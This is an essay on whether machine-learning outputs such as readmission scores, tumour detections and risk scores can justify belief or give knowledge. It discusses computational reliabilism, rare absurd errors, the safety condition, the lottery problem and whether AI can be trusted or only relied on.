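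Lean checks only what someone has formalized. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers from the same collection after a sign error was found. None of the three had been checked in Lean. OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data" and warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors, so a mathematician has good reason to rely on the papers that have one and to check the others line by line.

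## Whether a source known to err can justify belief

Nobody can check a readmission score line by line, as a mathematician can check a proof, because a neural network may perform millions of calculations to produce it, and few of them mean anything to a doctor. The hospital may still be right to act on the score, but that doesn't settle whether a doctor who reads "1% risk" has good grounds to believe that her patient won't return, or whether she *knows* it if the belief turns out to be true.

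### Computational reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes this theory, process reliabilism, as the first and most widely discussed of its kind. The theory allows a source that sometimes errs to justify belief, and it doesn't require the believer to understand the process. People had justified beliefs about what they saw long before anyone knew how the eye works.

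Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of *epistemic opacity*: a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know every step that matters to justifying its result. The computer may discard steps before anyone sees them, or there may be too many to check in a lifetime. Mathematicians prove statements about all whole numbers without inspecting each one, by methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek likewise name four ways to justify a result without surveying each step, which are verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. For the readmission model, the hospital would compare scores with outcomes, test the model under varied conditions, look at its record in use, and ask whether doctors who know the field think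 it deserves their confidence.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends this theory, *computational reliabilism*, to machine learning. The main alternative is to justify an output by showing how the model arrived at it. Durán and Pozzi (2025) object in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that this usually takes a second program to explain the first, and that the second may also be wrong, so it seems to need a third. This regress is less serious than it looks because people can test an explanation directly. If the explaining program attributes a high score to living alone, the hospital can change that entry and see whether the score falls. But this test shows only what influenced the score, not whether the score is correct.

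Durán doesn't think a high success rate is enough to make an algorithm reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still judges the network unreliable, because no theory of crime links criminality to the curve of a person's mouth.

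A reliabilist could reach the same verdict by considering where the police would use the network. About 40% of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network is right about 95% of people in each group, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about five in six of the people it flags would not be criminals.

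Grote, Genin and Sullivan have a more general worry about computational reliabilism. Expert judgment and a record of use are good evidence only where experts already have sound standards for using such models, but Grote and colleagues point out that machine learning disrupts those standards when it enters a field. Judges, for example, still disagree about how much weight to give a risk score. The theory may therefore assume an account of when a model's output deserves belief, although it should provide one.

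The objection is strongest where outcomes are slow or ambiguous. A hospital can check both the model and the doctors who vouch for it, because it sees within 30 days whether a patient has returned. But a court that jails a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have turned up if released. If judges trust a risk score only because other judges do, their confidence adds no evidence that the score is right.

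### Rare but absurd errors

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an objection Humphreys made in a 2020 talk. Humphreys argued that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. A single egregious mistake can show that a source doesn't provide knowledge, even if it is too rare to affect the success rate.

Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when storing the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit number too small to hold it. The software had worked in earlier flights and in testing. Anyone who judged it only by how often it had worked would have called it reliable the day before the launch, and one failure would hardly have lowered its success rate.

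Durán's reply depends on why the error occurred:

- A random fault is bad luck and doesn't make the system unreliable. To find out, users should run it again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their confidence until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system.
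- If users relied on a poor sign of reliability, such as accuracy alone for the "criminal" faces, they must replace it when a better one becomes available.
- If nobody thought to check something, wider scrutiny may reveal it. An American system for detecting opioid misuse flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

Durán accepts that these conditions probably won't cover every case. Running the system again is a particularly weak test for predictive algorithms. Many trained models always give the same output for the same input, so almost all their errors will recur. Rerunning them can therefore give us grounds to excuse a temporary hardware fault, but few other errors.

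Suppose two models check 1,000 chest scans for tumours, and each gets 20 wrong. Model A's mistakes all concern faint shadows that radiologists also argue about. Nineteen of model B's mistakes are similar, but in the other it classifies a patient with a fist-sized tumour as healthy. A reliabilist who counts only errors must rate both models 98% reliable. For Humphreys, model B's mistake about the large tumour could disqualify it as a source of knowledge. Durán would run the scan again and, if the mistake recurred, look for its cause. If the scan came from an unusual machine, the hospital could stop using model B on scans from that machine and keep using it for the rest.

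This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain why an absurd error should count for more than a subtle one. An absurd error may do more harm, but harm belongs in the decision about whether to act. A better reason is that the blunder is evidence about how model B works. A model that responds to tumours should find a huge one easier to detect than a faint one. If model B misses a huge one, it may be responding to something else, and its 98% may not carry over to other hospitals.

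The hospital can test this suspicion by running model B on 300 further scans with large tumours. If it finds the tumour in all of them, its failure rate on such scans is probably below 1%, and the hospital should worry much less about the blunder. An absurd error like this is most dangerous when nobody looks at the scans, because a radiologist who glanced at each one would catch it more easily than model A's subtle mistakes.

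### Accuracy without robustness

A belief can be true and justified and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a stopped clock shows 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. She has good reason to believe what clocks show, and she is right about the time, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an accurate model can leave its users in a similar position. The example comes from DeGrave and colleagues' work on models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and a model could partly tell the collections apart by irrelevant details such as the space above a patient's shoulders. Even if such a model is usually right, its answer in a particular case may depend on how the patient was standing for the X-ray.

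Vandenburgh explains what is missing with the *safety condition*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning it is also true in similar situations where the person would hold it. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe, because a minute later she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. DeGrave and colleagues ran a comparable test on the X-ray models. When they combined healthy lungs with background details from infected patients' images, the models did worse.

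Safety depends on where a model is used as well as on the model itself. If a model can't distinguish COVID-19 from SARS, a related disease, this hardly matters where SARS is almost unknown. But in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of COVID-19 is unsafe, because the model could easily have given the same output for a patient with SARS. Distribution shift can in this way remove knowledge without making a particular answer false.

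A model can meet this condition even if it uses irrelevant information. Vandenburgh describes a model that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 1 or 0, and should report the value of x. It calculates x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The calculation uses y, which is irrelevant, but the answer is always right, so the model is safe. A model also doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer by altering one pixel, but people can deceive human witnesses too. The model's safety depends on whether such tampering is likely where the hospital uses it.

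Users need to know how often a model was right in the past and have some idea of which changes would make it wrong. An output is safe if it could not easily have been wrong in similar cases, but "easily" and "similar" are vague, so a developer can't measure safety until somebody decides which alternatives count.

### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilists face the same difficulty, since a success rate always depends on which cases are counted. If every possible input counts, almost no image classifier is reliable. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed a classifier vehicles in many different poses, and it misclassified 97% of the poses. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet it seems too strict to conclude from its errors on overturned buses that nobody can justifiably believe it about an upright one.

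Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over a local range. On this view, a belief can count as the result of a reliable process if the model is reliable for inputs similar enough to the actual one. Model B could then justify a belief about an ordinary scan even though it fails on scans from an unusual machine.

A method's reliability has to be judged over a range of cases large enough to rule out luck. Someone who adds numbers when she should multiply them gets 2 × 2 right only because 2 + 2 is also 4. If the range contained only that problem, her method would count as perfectly reliable.

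A local range can also show that an overall accuracy figure is too high for some cases. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that infer gender from photographs. One was correct for about 99% of lighter-skinned men but only about 65% of darker-skinned women. On Buijsman's proposal, the program could justify a belief about a lighter-skinned man and fail to justify one about a darker-skinned woman, although the user did the same thing in both cases.

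This fits how a careful hospital would use test results, but it brings back the problem of reference classes, since the same X-ray can be grouped by the patient's age or by the machine that took it. The proposal is most useful when developers have tested the groups that matter and users can tell which group a case belongs to.

### The lottery problem

Suppose someone holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery with one winner. Before the draw, she has overwhelming evidence that her ticket will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it will. If she later reads in a newspaper that another number won, most people would say she knows she lost, even if newspapers misprint results more often than once in a million. The odds of being right therefore can't explain why she is said to know in the second case but not in the first.

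One explanation is that the newspaper's report depends on the result. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but her calculation of the odds would have been the same. Vandenburgh discusses a similar case from legal philosophy. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is the most likely owner, but it seems wrong to punish it or end the investigation on that basis. The 80% figure would be the same whichever bus had caused the crash.

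Some accurate models give no better evidence than this. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will be right most of the time. At that rate, a model that classified all 1,000 patients in a clinic as healthy would be right for 980 of them. A model that detected 18 of the 20 sick patients and wrongly flagged 18 healthy ones would also be right for 980, but its outputs would depend on who was ill, so only this second model would give a doctor new evidence about her patient.

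A 99% prediction about a person can rest on odds alone, like the belief that a lottery ticket will lose, or on evidence that responds to the facts, like a belief based on a newspaper report. Of 1,000 patients with a 1% readmission risk, about ten will return, and their records may not show which ten. A doctor who believes that one of these patients won't return is much like the ticket holder, and if the patient does return, the model hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. But if a model finds broken bones in X-rays with 99% accuracy because it responds to the breaks, its answer is more like the newspaper's report, and a mistake calls for an explanation. The doctor can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of evidence the model provides.

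The safety condition doesn't settle the matter. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. The 20% chance that another company owned the bus is plausibly above that threshold, but a one-in-a-million chance of winning the lottery is plausibly below it, which would mean that the ticket holder does know she will lose. With a threshold low enough to avoid this, very remote errors would also count as nearby, and few models could give anyone knowledge.

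Denying that a lottery ticket holder knows her ticket will lose also creates a problem. Someone on a modest salary seems to know that she won't be able to buy a mansion this year. But if she holds a ticket for a large enough prize, this depends on the ticket losing. If she can't know that it will lose, it is hard to see how she can know that she won't be able to buy the mansion. Philosophers disagree about which of these judgments to give up.

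### Whether acting requires knowledge

Some philosophers hold that people should treat a claim as settled, and act on it, only if they know it is true. Vandenburgh uses this view to argue that a model deserves trust only if its users can know its outputs are correct.

The lottery gives the view some support. If the prize is $500,000, a one-in-a-million chance of winning it is worth 50 cents on average. Someone who sells her ticket for a cent because she treats losing as a fact makes a bad bargain, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose.

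She could have avoided the mistake by using the probability, as the hospital does when it gives extra care to a patient with only a 20% risk of returning. The hospital acts without knowing that the patient will return, but it needs good grounds for the 20% figure. Defenders of the knowledge requirement can reply that the hospital acts on its knowledge of the risk. That is reasonable, but it means the hospital doesn't need to know what will happen to the patient.

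Probability seems less adequate when an institution blames somebody. A court that convicts a man declares that he committed the crime, and a 99% rate of guilt among similar men doesn't seem to justify that declaration. Parole decisions, however, concern future risk, and probabilities are relevant evidence of that. A prisoner may still object that a risk score describes people like him and not anything he has decided to do.

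### Trust and reliance

Vandenburgh uses "trust" to mean treating a model's output as sufficient for belief, and leaves aside any moral meaning. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that without the moral meaning this isn't trust at all. When we trust people to do something, we are confident that they will do it, think them competent to do it, and make ourselves vulnerable to their not doing it. The same can be true when we rely on AI. But we also expect people we trust to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and we may feel betrayed if they let us down. Ryan holds that AI has no feelings and can't bear responsibility, so we can rely on it but not trust it.

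Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats women well only because he fears legal penalties. His female staff can rely on him to behave, but they have no reason to trust him. If he stopped, they might be disappointed without feeling betrayed, since they never thought he had good motives.

Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Somebody who says she trusts her satnav may mean only that it usually gets her home. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about whether that factor is goodwill, commitment or something else. But Ryan also worries that if a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, calling the software trustworthy may draw attention away from the company that built it. This practical concern would remain even if software could be trustworthy in some sense.

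Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that morally trustworthy AI is unnecessary as well as unavailable. They consider a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child mistreatment out of 20 to help staff decide whether to investigate. The staff have information the tool lacks, for instance that parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, but they struggle to tell when the score is wrong. Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person wouldn't solve this problem, because good intentions don't make someone good at predicting harm to children.

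Dorsch and Deroy suggest that trust is more useful when there is no track record to go on. For example, someone might let her partner cut her hair for the first time because she knows he will be careful. A model trained and tested on cases with known answers does have a track record, so they want it to report how reliable each score is. Staff should treat a score of 18 differently if the model is 80% confident in it than if it is only 20% confident.

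This is a good proposal, but their description of it treats the F1 score, which summarises a model's performance over a whole set of cases, as the model's confidence in a single prediction. In the hospital example, 60% of the patients labelled "yes" return, and 40% of all those who return were labelled "yes", which gives an F1 score of 0.48. That score is the same for every patient, so it can't help a nurse decide which label to doubt. She needs a probability for each patient, and somebody has to check that those probabilities are calibrated.

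A reply in the same journal later in 2024 accepts that users should make full use of reliability scores but argues that the scores are a limited guide. New cases may differ from the test data, and whoever chooses which scores to report may choose badly or with a bias. The problem is greater for general-purpose language models. A chatbot's score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do at the many other tasks people give it, and nobody can test all of those tasks in advance.

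The reply concludes that morally trustworthy AI, if anyone could build it, might help to fill this gap. The limits it describes are real, but its conclusion is doubtful, because a chatbot that cared about its users could still be wrong about its own abilities, as a kind doctor can be. The reply also mentions the option of trusting the engineers and regulators who choose the scores. A hospital that buys a model can't repeat every test, so it has to trust the seller to disclose the bad results along with the good. If the seller hides the bad results, the hospital has reason to feel betrayed.
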